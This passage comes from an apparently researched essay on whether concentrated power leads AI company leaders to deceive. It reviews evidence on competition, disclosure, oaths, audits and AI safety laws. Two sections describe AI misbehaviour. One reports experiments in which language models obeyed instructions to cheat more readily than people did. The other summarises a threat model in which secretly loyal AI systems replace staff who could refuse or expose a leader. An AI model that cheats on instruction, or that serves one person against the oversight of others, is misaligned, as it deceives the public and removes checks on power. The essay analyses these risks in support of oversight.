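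Their staff have power too. About 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, and a company that depends on researchers whom rivals would gladly hire needs to keep their trust. According to Sataua, Altman told Fortune that governments, competitors and investors all put pressure on OpenAI. If so many people can refuse a leader, he may not have the kind of concentrated power these findings are about.

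Some of these leaders have limited their own power. Anthropic's founders could have kept the right to elect the whole board, as Musk did, but they gave a trust the right to elect most of it. A theory that powerful people simply take more power would not predict this.

The argument about individuals is correct, since no study in this field can show that a particular leader lies. But checks on leaders don't require that proof. A shop owner who counts the money in every till each evening isn't accusing any cashier of theft. The owner only needs to know that some cashiers would steal if nobody checked.

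The arguments about journalists and staff are weaker. They assume that checks keep leaders honest, as the opportunity explanation predicts, so they give reason to trust a leader only while those checks last. They also apply to some companies more than others. OpenAI's employees could threaten to follow Altman elsewhere because the board had removed him. If xAI's employees lost trust in Musk, they could resign, but they couldn't make anyone dismiss him.

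### Could competition be the real cause?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its competitors wouldn't stop. That points to another explanation, that companies deceive because they have too little power over their market rather than because their leaders have too much power inside the company.

The economist Andrei Shleifer made the general argument in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004). Suppose two importers each owe $10 of duty on a crate, and one bribes a customs officer $3 to let the crate through free. It saves $7 and can cut its price by $5. The other importer must now bribe someone too, even if its owner hates bribery, or lose its customers. Similarly, a company that inflates its profits gets a higher share price and can raise money more cheaply, which puts pressure on honest rivals to inflate theirs. Shleifer still didn't want less competition, because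 he thought that in the long run it makes societies richer, and that richer people demand more ethical behavior.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) tested this kind of pressure in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle-emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations. Drivers want their cars to pass, and they can go elsewhere next time if a station fails them. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The effect may be especially strong where rules limit prices, because stations that can't compete on price can still compete by being lenient.

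The owner of a small emissions-testing station has hardly any power over anyone, so widespread cheating doesn't require concentrated power. But the study found only a correlation, and busy areas with many stations may differ in other ways. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. A driver wants a false pass because other people breathe the fumes, while a hospital that buys an AI system wants to know whether it works, so competition for the hospital's business could reward honesty. A customer who wants a model with fewer restrictions, and doesn't bear the risk to everyone else, is a closer parallel to the driver.

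Competition and power can also combine to encourage deceit. As in the earlier example of a chief executive considering fraud, deceit pays when the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Competition mostly raises the gain, and concentrated power mostly lowers the expected penalty. Suppose a false claim that a model passed its safety tests would normally earn a company $50 million, but the expected penalty is $100 million, so the claim doesn't pay. If a rival is about to release a better model, the claim might be worth $200 million, which is more than the penalty. The claim would also pay without a rival if the chief executive controlled the board so firmly that the expected penalty fell to $40 million.

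Four observations at AI developers would help to separate the two causes.

The timing of false claims could help show whether competition or power drives them. If competition drives them, they should cluster around rivals' launches and become rarer when a company is far ahead. If power drives them, they should become more common after a leader gains control, even if the market hasn't changed.

Who was deceived also helps show whether power or competition better explains the deception. Misleading customers or investors can help a company beat its rivals, but misleading its own directors usually doesn't win customers. Toner's claim that Altman concealed his ownership of the Startup Fund from the board, if true, is therefore better explained by power. The claim about the missing safety review in India could fit either explanation, since skipping a review also gets a product out sooner.

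A third test is to compare companies in the same market that are controlled differently. xAI, which Musk controls, scored 14 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, while IBM, which has no controlling owner, scored 95. Concentrated power could explain the gap, but so could competition, because IBM isn't racing to build the most capable model. A better comparison would use only the leading developers, but there are too few of them to give a reliable answer.

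The last test of whether competition or concentrated power causes the deception would be an agreement between the companies to slow down together. Misleading claims should become rarer after the slowdown if competition causes them, provided that each company can see that the others are keeping to the agreement, but should continue if concentrated power is the cause. In September 2026 Altman said he thought the leading companies would reach some kind of agreement on safety.

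Amodei has made a promise that may provide evidence sooner. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. But Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown and warning that Anthropic will lose to rivals unless its AI learns to improve itself. Altman has similarly said he would tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest" if safety required it, but both promises are easy to make before a rival pulls ahead.

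### When fewer people can refuse

A leader who wants to deceive outsiders usually needs help. Somebody has to prepare the false report, and others will notice that it doesn't match what they know. Any of them can object, resign or tell a journalist.

Leaders have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this obstacle for someone who wants to seize control of a country. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might be loyal to one person, either openly or through secret training. A small group might also have sole access to the most capable systems.

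Their paper is about coups, but the same reasoning applies to lies. Suppose 40 employees know that a safety report is false, and each has a 5% chance of telling someone outside. By the same arithmetic as for OpenAI's former employees, the chance that at least one does is 87%. If AI systems do most of the work and only four people know, the chance falls to 19%, even though nobody has become less honest and the law and the board have not changed.

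The calculation assumes that employees decide independently, which is doubtful. People often speak up because a colleague has, or stay silent because everyone else does. It also assumes that AI systems never report anything. A developer could train its systems to refuse to falsify results, or to alert the board. The systems can also leave detailed records, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching old records. But the company decides how to train its systems and who may read the records, and a chief executive can't control an employee's conscience in the same way.

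No study has yet tested the prediction that AI companies become less candid as machines replace their staff. Replacing staff could increase controllers' power inside their companies even if nobody's votes changed. It would also weaken the sceptic's best argument, since a threat by 700 people to resign matters less if the company can do without them.

### Telling a machine to cheat

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 studies, with more than 8,000 participants, on how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. In the main task, people earned more for reporting higher die rolls. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine report for them.

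How people instructed the machine greatly affected how honest they were. About 95% of participants were honest when they reported their own die rolls. Among those who delegated, about three-quarters were honest if they had to write explicit rules, such as reporting a 6 whenever the die showed a 3. Only 12% to 16% were honest if they set a dial between accuracy and profit and left the machine to work out what to report, which allowed them to get the money without spelling out the lie.

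In other studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person. They didn't consistently request more cheating from models than from people. But models were far more likely than people to obey instructions to cheat as much as possible. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The warnings that worked best specifically forbade cheating on the task.

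A chief executive can give vague orders to people too, as HealthSouth's did when he told his finance chief to "fix it". The vagueness may ease his conscience as much as using an AI system does. But a finance chief might refuse, and a company may have to replace several before it finds one who won't. An AI system that always obeyed would make that search unnecessary.

The participants weren't powerful and played for small sums, so the experiments don't show that powerful people delegate more lies than others do. Newer models may also refuse more often than those in the studies. But people who run large organisations delegate nearly everything, usually by setting goals, the kind of instruction that produced the most cheating. If they begin to give those goals to machines, a machine might write a false report without being told to lie, and no employee would have had to agree to write it.

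## Does disclosure make powerful people more truthful?

If AI systems take over employees' work, fewer insiders will be able to expose a false report, and outsiders will depend more on what companies must publish. Several studies found that publishing facts about powerful people improved their behavior, mostly where somebody else had recorded the facts or where readers could punish misconduct. When powerful people write the disclosure and nobody can check it, they can exaggerate. Declaring a conflict of interest can also make someone's advice worse.

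### Growth figures and night lights

Governments publish their own economic growth figures and want them to be high. In a democracy, opposition parties and journalists can challenge a figure that looks wrong, but in a dictatorship hardly anyone can. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) tested these figures against satellite images of countries' lights at night. This light rises and falls with real economic activity but is very hard for a government to fake, according to a Becker Friedman Institute summary with the same title.

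Countries use light differently, so a country's income can't be calculated directly from its lights. Martinez looked at the elasticity, the percentage by which reported GDP rises when light rises by 1%. If light increases by 10% in a democracy and in an autocracy, the democracy reports 3% growth, an elasticity of 0.3, and the autocracy reports about 4%, an elasticity of 0.4. If the same increase in light reflects the same true growth in both countries, the autocracy has added about a third to its true growth.

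Martinez found that the elasticity was indeed larger in autocracies, and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 4% would be reported as 5.4%. After 20 years at those rates, the economy would be 2.2 times its original size, but the official figures would put it at 2.9 times.

In an earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, Martinez (2017) found that differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanization and electrification did not explain the gap. He tested these because the relationship between light and economic growth may differ between countries. An autocracy might grow through industries that need little light, or might have worse statisticians who make honest mistakes.

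The timing of the gap is more convincing. The gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid, when it could no longer get money by looking poor. Honest mistakes and unusual street lighting wouldn't produce this pattern.

The method also uses democracies as its baseline, though they may exaggerate growth too. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors used night lights to study democracies and found that over-reported growth came before rises in the government's popularity. An overstatement of about 1% went with a 0.5% increase in the share of voters who intended to support the government. If democracies do exaggerate, autocracies exaggerate by more than 35%. For example, if democracies overstate growth by 10%, autocracies overstate it by about 49%, since 1.1 × 1.35 ≈ 1.49.

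These results fit the opportunity explanation, because the gap was also larger where there were fewer constraints on exaggeration. But they don't show who lied. For example, a provincial official may inflate his figures to please the capital, deceiving the dictator as well as the public.

### Promises that voters can check

Countries differ in many ways besides transparency, so an experiment that changes only transparency is useful. Lang and Schudy (2020), in *(Dis)honesty and the Value of Transparency for Campaign Promises*, put students in groups of five. In each round, one member, the official, divided a pot of money. Before each later round, the official and a randomly chosen challenger each promised to keep no more than a certain share, and the group voted. The winner was free to break the promise. In the transparent version, voters could see what the official had taken in earlier rounds.

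The table gives average results for that version and three others. An equal split would have left the official with 20%.

| What voters could see | Share promised | Share taken | Promises broken | Officials re-elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the official took | 23% | 37% | 36% | 49% |
| Only their own income | 17% | 41% | 78% | 42% |
| Only their own income, but outside observers could see broken promises | 20% | 42% | 69% | 41% |
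| Neither | 21% | 60% | 76% | 33% |

Transparency roughly halved the number of broken promises. In the main comparison, between the first and last rows, the students might have differed, because Lang and Schudy ran the transparent sessions in 2018 and the fully opaque ones in 2022. But they ran the sessions in the second row alongside the transparent ones, and officials in those sessions also broke more than three-quarters of their promises.

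Embarrassment alone seems to have made little difference, since officials broke 69% of their promises in front of outside observers who had no vote. Seeing their own incomes may have protected voters more. Officials then took 41% of the pot instead of 60%, although they were no more honest. Voters couldn't work out exactly what the official had taken, because a computer added a random amount to everyone's income, but perhaps officials feared that a very low income would look suspicious.

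Lang and Schudy describe an official's satisfaction with one round as

sM − C(s − π),

where M is the pot, s the share she takes and π the share she promised to take. C is how bad she feels about breaking her promise. It is zero if she takes no more than she promised. When nobody can see what she takes, only C restrains her. When voters can see, she may also lose the next election.

The threat of losing office works only if office is worth keeping, which is why transparency can make promises less generous. Suppose the pot is 100 points, the official feels no guilt, and voters always re-elect officials who keep their word and never those who don't. Each round had an 80% chance of leading to another, so she can expect five rounds, counting the present one. If she promised to take 20 points and does so each round, she expects 5 × 20 = 100 points. If she takes everything now and then gets 20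 points a round as an ordinary citizen under an official who takes 20, she expects 100 + 4 × 20 = 180, so she will break the promise. She would keep it only if it let her take at least a third of the pot. At a third, both choices are worth about 167 points.

Sensible voters would therefore distrust a very generous promise from a selfish candidate. In the experiment, candidates promised to take slightly more when voters could check (23%) than when they couldn't (21%), but that difference could be due to chance (p = .072). The difference was larger between the versions that ran at the same time (23% and 17%). In every version, candidates promised to take much less than a third, so they either had some scruples or hadn't done this calculation.

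People kept about a quarter of the promises even when no voter could check them. Transparency gave those who would otherwise have broken their promises a reason to keep them, but this does not mean it made them care about keeping their word.

### Audit reports before an election

Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, studied whether real voters punish politicians for what they learn about them. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery, auditing how their mayors had spent federal money, and publishing the findings. Ferraz and Finan compared 373 first-term mayors, some from towns audited before the 2004 elections and others from towns audited afterwards, matching towns where auditors had found the same number of violations.

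They counted rigged contracts, diverted money and inflated bills. In one town, the government paid 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million, and the builder gave the mayor's family an apartment.

On average, publishing audit results had no clear effect on re-election. But where auditors had found two violations, publishing them before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, from about 41%. With three violations, it fell by almost 14 points. In towns with a local radio station, publication cut the chance of re-election by 11 points for mayors with two violations and raised it by 17 points for mayors with none.

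Voters seem to have expected some corruption and to have punished only mayors who were more corrupt than they had assumed. So exposure does a politician little harm where everyone already thinks politicians steal. If the public comes to assume that all AI companies exaggerate their safety, a company caught exaggerating may not lose much either.

The Brazilian results concern voters' behavior, not mayors' honesty. The audits covered money that towns had received between 2001 and 2003, mostly before any mayor knew about the lottery, so fear of exposure could hardly have influenced how they spent it. But Ferraz and Finan cite a study by Reinikka and Svensson in which publicity did change officials' conduct: an information campaign in Uganda raised the share of their funding that schools received by 13%.

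### Old facts in a new place

Disclosure can matter even when the facts are already public. Since 2000, the US mine safety regulator has published records of inspections, violations and injuries on its website, where few people look at them. In 2010, after the Upper Big Branch mine disaster killed 29 people, Congress required mine owners registered with the SEC to also list their serious violations in their financial reports. They also had to announce any imminent-danger order within four business days.

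*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to file such reports. Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to the other mines, and injuries by 13%. But miners also produced less per hour, which cost the companies about 0.9% of revenue.

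Investors probably caused part of the change. When a company disclosed a dangerous mine, its share price fell by 0.41% on average, and mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertise themselves as socially responsible. The reaction was stronger when the news appeared in a company filing than when it appeared only on the regulator's website, and the filing also made it harder for executives to claim they hadn't known.

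Anger about the disaster might have pushed large, well-known companies to improve even without the new rule. Christensen and colleagues tested this by looking at how mines responded to a 2006 law that followed similar accidents but applied to every mine, and found that the two groups had reacted in the same way. The drop in injuries may also be overstated, because mines report their own injuries and the new rule gave some of them a reason to leave out minor ones. But inspectors count the violations, and those fell by nearly as much.

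The mine owners had little chance to make their mines look safer than they were, because government inspectors had already written down the facts. A company that has to describe its safety in its own words has far more opportunity to exaggerate it.

### Advisers who declare an interest

Many rules require people to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a doctor's payments from a drug company or a director's shares in a supplier. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure helps the people it is meant to protect, and found that it can hurt them.

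Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full. The experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins worth between $10 and $27. Some students, the advisers, examined each jar closely and suggested a value. The others, the estimators, read the suggestion, saw the jar for ten seconds from about three feet away, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and half of them had to disclose this incentive in large type under their suggestion.

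| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers exaggerated about twice as much when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Cain and his colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisers may raise their figure because they expect the warning to make people discount it. They may also feel that misleading someone is acceptable once they have warned him. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later examined both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

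Estimators discounted the advice more after a warning, though not significantly more, and their guesses were less accurate. They had no way of knowing how much to discount it. They earned $1.25 a round, compared with $1.59 when the conflict was hidden, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .052).

A flaw in the jar experiment was that students tended to undervalue the coins, so someone who sensibly discounted inflated advice could end up further from the truth. Cain's second experiment used the sale prices of local houses, which people judged better, and kept each of the 261 participants with the same partner for four rounds. The houses sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,000, and those who disclosed it suggested $255,000. A later repeat of this experiment again found more biased advice with disclosure,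 but little clear effect on recipients' guesses.

Later experiments disagree about how general the problem is. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure looks helpful mainly in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. In medicine and similar settings, the bias is often unintentional, and a doctor who believes her own advice won't sound dishonest. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

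None of the advisers held office, but they had information that others needed and couldn't easily get, as powerful people often do. The result is a reason not to treat an admission as a safeguard. A company that calls its safety goals nonbinding, as Anthropic now does, has been candid about them but may also feel freer to miss them, though no experiment has tested this.

### Oaths and signatures

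A simpler idea is to ask people to promise to tell the truth. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* reports a test of 21 different oaths with 21,506 British and American participants, who played an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath. The other 11 had no significant benefit.

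In a megastudy described by IESE Business School, the most effective oath named the specific behavior participants promised to avoid. Oaths that mentioned how most people behave worked moderately well, while appeals to morality or social responsibility did surprisingly little. Two of the oaths worked better when participants retyped the words instead of ticking a box. Neither experts nor ordinary people could predict which oaths would work best, which is a good reason to test an oath before putting it into law.

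Honesty oaths generally have small benefits. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers several experiments, found an average effect that would reduce the share of people who cheat from 40% to about 35%. In one of the experiments, the oath made people more dishonest, perhaps because they resented it.

The trial closest to the question of power is reported in *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* Future managers sent messages that could mislead another player, and some had the chance to sign an honesty oath first. Without the oath, 56% of messages were dishonest, compared with 41% among those offered it. That overall difference is not very reliable (p = .070, on a lenient one-sided test), but the share of participants who were honest in both of their messages more than tripled. The oath worked better against lies that hurt the other player than against lies that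 benefited both. These results are encouraging, but future managers aren't yet in charge of anyone, and they had little to gain from lying in the laboratory.

Later experiments have not supported the claim that people are more honest when they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. Lisa Shu and four colleagues made that claim about tax and insurance forms in 2012. Many people believed it for several years, and governments spent time and effort applying it. *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End*, by Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, found no effect in five experiments. All five of the original researchers joined them for a larger repeat of one of the 2012 experiments, which also found no effect.

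The journal retracted the original paper in September 2021, as *Retraction for Shu et al* records. One of its experiments used data from a car insurance company. Data Colada's *Clusterfake* states that somebody fabricated those data but does not establish who.

The signature that American executives put on their companies' accounts is different because the law backs it with a penalty. Since 2002, chief executives and finance chiefs have had to certify the accounts personally, and knowingly certifying false ones is a crime. Signing may not make them feel any more obliged to be honest, but it makes it harder for them to blame a subordinate later, if a prosecutor can show what they knew.

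### Truthfulness duties in AI law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model.

Voters in Lang and Schudy's transparent version had a similar advantage, since they could compare a promise with what happened. The experiment also suggests that companies may respond to California's law by promising less, since breaking a published framework is now illegal there and writing a vague one is much safer. Many of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored already relied on phrases such as "may consider".

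SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. For the largest developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. This protects an honest engineer whose forecast turns out to be wrong, but it also means a false statement alone isn't enough for a penalty. Investigators would need internal messages or test results showing what the company knew at the time, as they would in the dispute over what Altman told his board about the safety panel.

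Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Losing control of a model, for instance, counts only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's security team knew about the Medicare breach for 29 days before anyone told the Australian agency, but the breach probably wouldn't have qualified because nobody was hurt. The reports are also confidential, so the law supports candour with officials more than openness with the public.

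The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the false safety claim in the earlier example was worth $50 million to the company that made it. With a one-in-three chance of exposure, a single maximum fine would add about $330,000 to the expected cost of lying, so most of the deterrence would have to come from loss of reputation and investors' lawsuits.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but sets a shorter deadline. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it happened, and false statements can bring fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states the reporting period begins only when the company knows about the incident, so a developer that rarely searches its agents' records will have fewer deadlines to meet than one that searches them daily.

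The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, including for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, which is more than it would gain from many lies, if exposure is at all likely.

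An early dispute over SB 53 concerned the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

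The group could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model. Outsiders could compare the two documents, but they couldn't see how OpenAI's staff had interpreted the framework before the release. Only California's attorney general can sue under the law, so a watchdog that finds a mismatch has to persuade the attorney general to investigate.

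## Which kinds of oversight reduce deception?

A watchdog can compare what a company publishes with what it promised, but checking whether the published statements are true requires inspecting the company from inside. Field experiments show that inspections can reduce deception considerably. The clearest success came from India, where researchers made auditors' income independent of the factories they audited. Inspectors whom a powerful person can choose, pay or dismiss have a weaker record.

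### Government auditors

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. The average project cost about $8,900, more than a typical village's annual budget. A local team ran each project and had to account for every rupiah, so anyone who stole money had to claim that the road had cost more than it did. The government normally audited about 4% of these projects. Olken chose some villages by lottery, and officials there learned before building began that their project would certainly be audited.

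After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten small holes in each one to work out how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about their wages. Even honest builders lose some sand and gravel, so Olken built four short test roads to measure this loss.

About 27.7% of the reported spending on the road was missing in villages with the usual small chance of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one (p = .058). When Olken included walls, culverts and other small works, the gap grew from 8.5 to 9.1 percentage points and was more reliable (p = .034). But when he compared only villages in the same district and at the same stage of the program, the gap for the road alone shrank to 4.8 points, which could be due to chance.

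The missing money is the difference between what officials said they spent and what the engineers estimated they spent, so it measures false reporting fairly directly. Officials reported prices accurately but overstated quantities. This makes sense, since an auditor can ask any supplier what gravel costs but has to dig up the road to learn how much is in it.

Officials responded to the threat of an audit, as the opportunity explanation predicts, and not to anything the auditors told them to fix. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and the threat worked about as well in villages that auditors had not yet visited as in those they had visited once.

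Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were mostly paperwork faults, such as an incomplete ledger or a missing receipt, which look suspicious but don't prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main penalty was that the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose, and Olken estimated that an audit cut the missing share in their villages to about 6%.

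Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors didn't check. The relatives may have been more reliable workers, or some officials may have replaced one way of profiting from the road with another.

Olken also tested whether villagers could do the checking themselves. In some villages he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending, and in others he added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40%, but on average the amount of missing money hardly changed. The invitations did reduce the amount missing from wages, because workers knew what they had been paid and wanted the rest, while each villager lost little from a thin layer of gravel. The comment forms helped only where schools handed them out, because elsewhere village leaders could steer them towards their supporters.

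Brazil's lottery audits provide evidence on a larger scale. Ferraz and Finan had shown that voters punished mayors whose audits revealed unusual corruption, but not that the audits changed how mayors behaved. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017) used later rounds of the same lottery to test whether they did. By then the lottery had picked some towns more than once, so they could compare towns in their first audit with towns that, by chance, had been audited before.

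In Brazil, auditors found 7.9% fewer acts of corruption in towns with a previous audit. Many such acts involve false documents, such as fake receipts or invoices from companies that exist only on paper. Previous audits had no clear effect on mismanagement, such as badly completed forms, so mayors don't seem to have just become more careful with paperwork. Avis and colleagues also tested whether mayors had become better at hiding corruption and found no support for this.

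The 8% fall is smaller than the fall of about 30% in missing money that Olken found, but the two studies made different comparisons. In Brazil, both groups of towns faced the same chance of another audit, so the 8% measures only the added effect of having been audited before. Mayors also learned from other towns' audits. Each additional audited neighbor reduced corruption by a further 7.5% in towns with an AM radio station, but made no difference in towns without local media. A study by Zamboni and Litschig, which Avis and colleagues cite, is closer to Olken's. The Brazilian government told 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later, and the share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20%.

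Brazilian mayors have no say in who audits them. The federal government hires the auditors through a competitive exam, pays them well and sends 10 to 15 of them to a town for a week or two. The auditors' headquarters decides which projects they inspect, and their reports go to prosecutors and the police. Audited towns were about 20% more likely to later see a police operation against corruption or a mayor's conviction. Avis and colleagues estimate that fear of these legal consequences explains 72% of the fall in corruption after audits. That figure depends on their model of how mayors and voters think, but it fits Olken's finding that audits reduced corruption more where officials had more to lose.

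Audits may also work better when politicians can't predict them. Avis and colleagues contrast their results in Brazil with those of Bobonis and co-authors in Puerto Rico, where audit reports published shortly before an election reduced corruption, but the effect had faded by later audits. Politicians in Puerto Rico could predict when they would be audited, while Brazilian mayors were chosen by a lottery they couldn't predict.

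### Auditors whom the factory pays

Governments often leave inspections to private firms. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though there were some safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

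Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical factory would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were therefore probably skipping measurements and inventing results.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked auditors' readings by sending independent engineers to measure the same pollutants in the same places. For particulate matter, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors working under the ordinary rules reported that 7% of factories were over the limit, but the engineers found that 59% were. The auditors reported that 73% of factories were just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings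 falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

The researchers then worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 of the 473 factories, which they chose at random. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A common pool paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported.
- Engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
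- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors in the new system falsely reported compliance in about 5 of every 100 readings, compared with about 29 in the old system. This was a drop of 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a factory was within the limit when they worked under the new rules. The same firms were more truthful under the new system, so a greater willingness among honest auditors to join it doesn't explain the result. This is some of the best evidence for the opportunity explanation, because a firm has the same character and is run by the same people whichever factory it audits.

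### Why a different paymaster changed the reports

An auditor who cares only about money has a reason to lie when

b + v > q × s.

Here b is any bribe, v is the future business the auditor would lose by telling the truth, q is the chance that somebody exposes the lie, and s is what he would lose if exposed. Under the old system, v was large because a factory that disliked an honest report could hire a more lenient auditor the next year, and other factories might hear about it. Hardly anyone repeated the readings, so q was close to zero. An auditor could therefore gain from lying even without a bribe.

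Random assignment and fixed pay left auditors with almost nothing to gain from leniency, because the factory could neither reward a lenient auditor nor replace a strict one. The repeat readings made exposure more likely, and the higher fee gave auditors more to lose if they were exposed. A factory could still offer a bribe, but it had to be larger. Suppose an auditor has a one-in-five chance of exposure, which would cost him 100,000 rupees. A bribe would have to exceed 20,000 rupees to be worth taking, and that is nearly what the factory used to pay for the whole audit.

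The parts of the reform also depend on one another. If the fee is fixed but factories still choose their auditors, they will choose lenient ones. If auditors are assigned at random but nobody repeats their readings, an auditor could collect the fee without visiting the factory. Higher pay alone may also do little. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires in which better wages reduced corruption only when an audit was reasonably likely.

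The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. There is some evidence that the accuracy bonus, added a year later, helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reports under the old system stayed flat. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat readings helped. When engineers unexpectedly repeated some auditors' readings under the old system, those auditors began to report more accurately there too.

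The factories responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. Six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and limiting their influence cuts it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

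This pattern matches the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten. The truth mattered to factories because the regulator had power over them and might act on what it read in a report.

The new system didn't end false reporting. Auditors still placed 39% of factories just below the limit for particulate matter, while the engineers placed 14% there. The study's funders also paid for the common pool, so the experiment didn't test whether factories would accept a permanent charge for auditors they couldn't choose.

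### Directors who oversee the auditor

Listed companies also pay their own auditors, which creates a conflict of interest. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tried to limit this conflict by making the board's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management, responsible for hiring, paying and supervising the auditor. The executives whose figures the auditor checks therefore no longer control the auditor's pay.

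There is some evidence that independent audit committees reduce fraud. Khanna and colleagues linked fraud to chief executives who had appointed many of the people they worked with, and found that only an independent audit committee weakened this link. The other usual monitors, inside and outside the company, seemed to make little difference. An audit committee deals directly with the accounts and the people who check them, so it can learn about a false figure without relying on the chief executive. But companies with independent committees may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the result.

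A chief executive can also weaken the audit committee without breaking the rules on independence. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* reports that companies with powerful chief executives are less likely to appoint accounting experts to the committee. They are especially unlikely to appoint the experts who would probably be most effective: those with experience, high status and no social ties to the chief executive. A retired surgeon with no connection to the company would count as independent, but might not notice that the company had recorded next quarter's sales too early.

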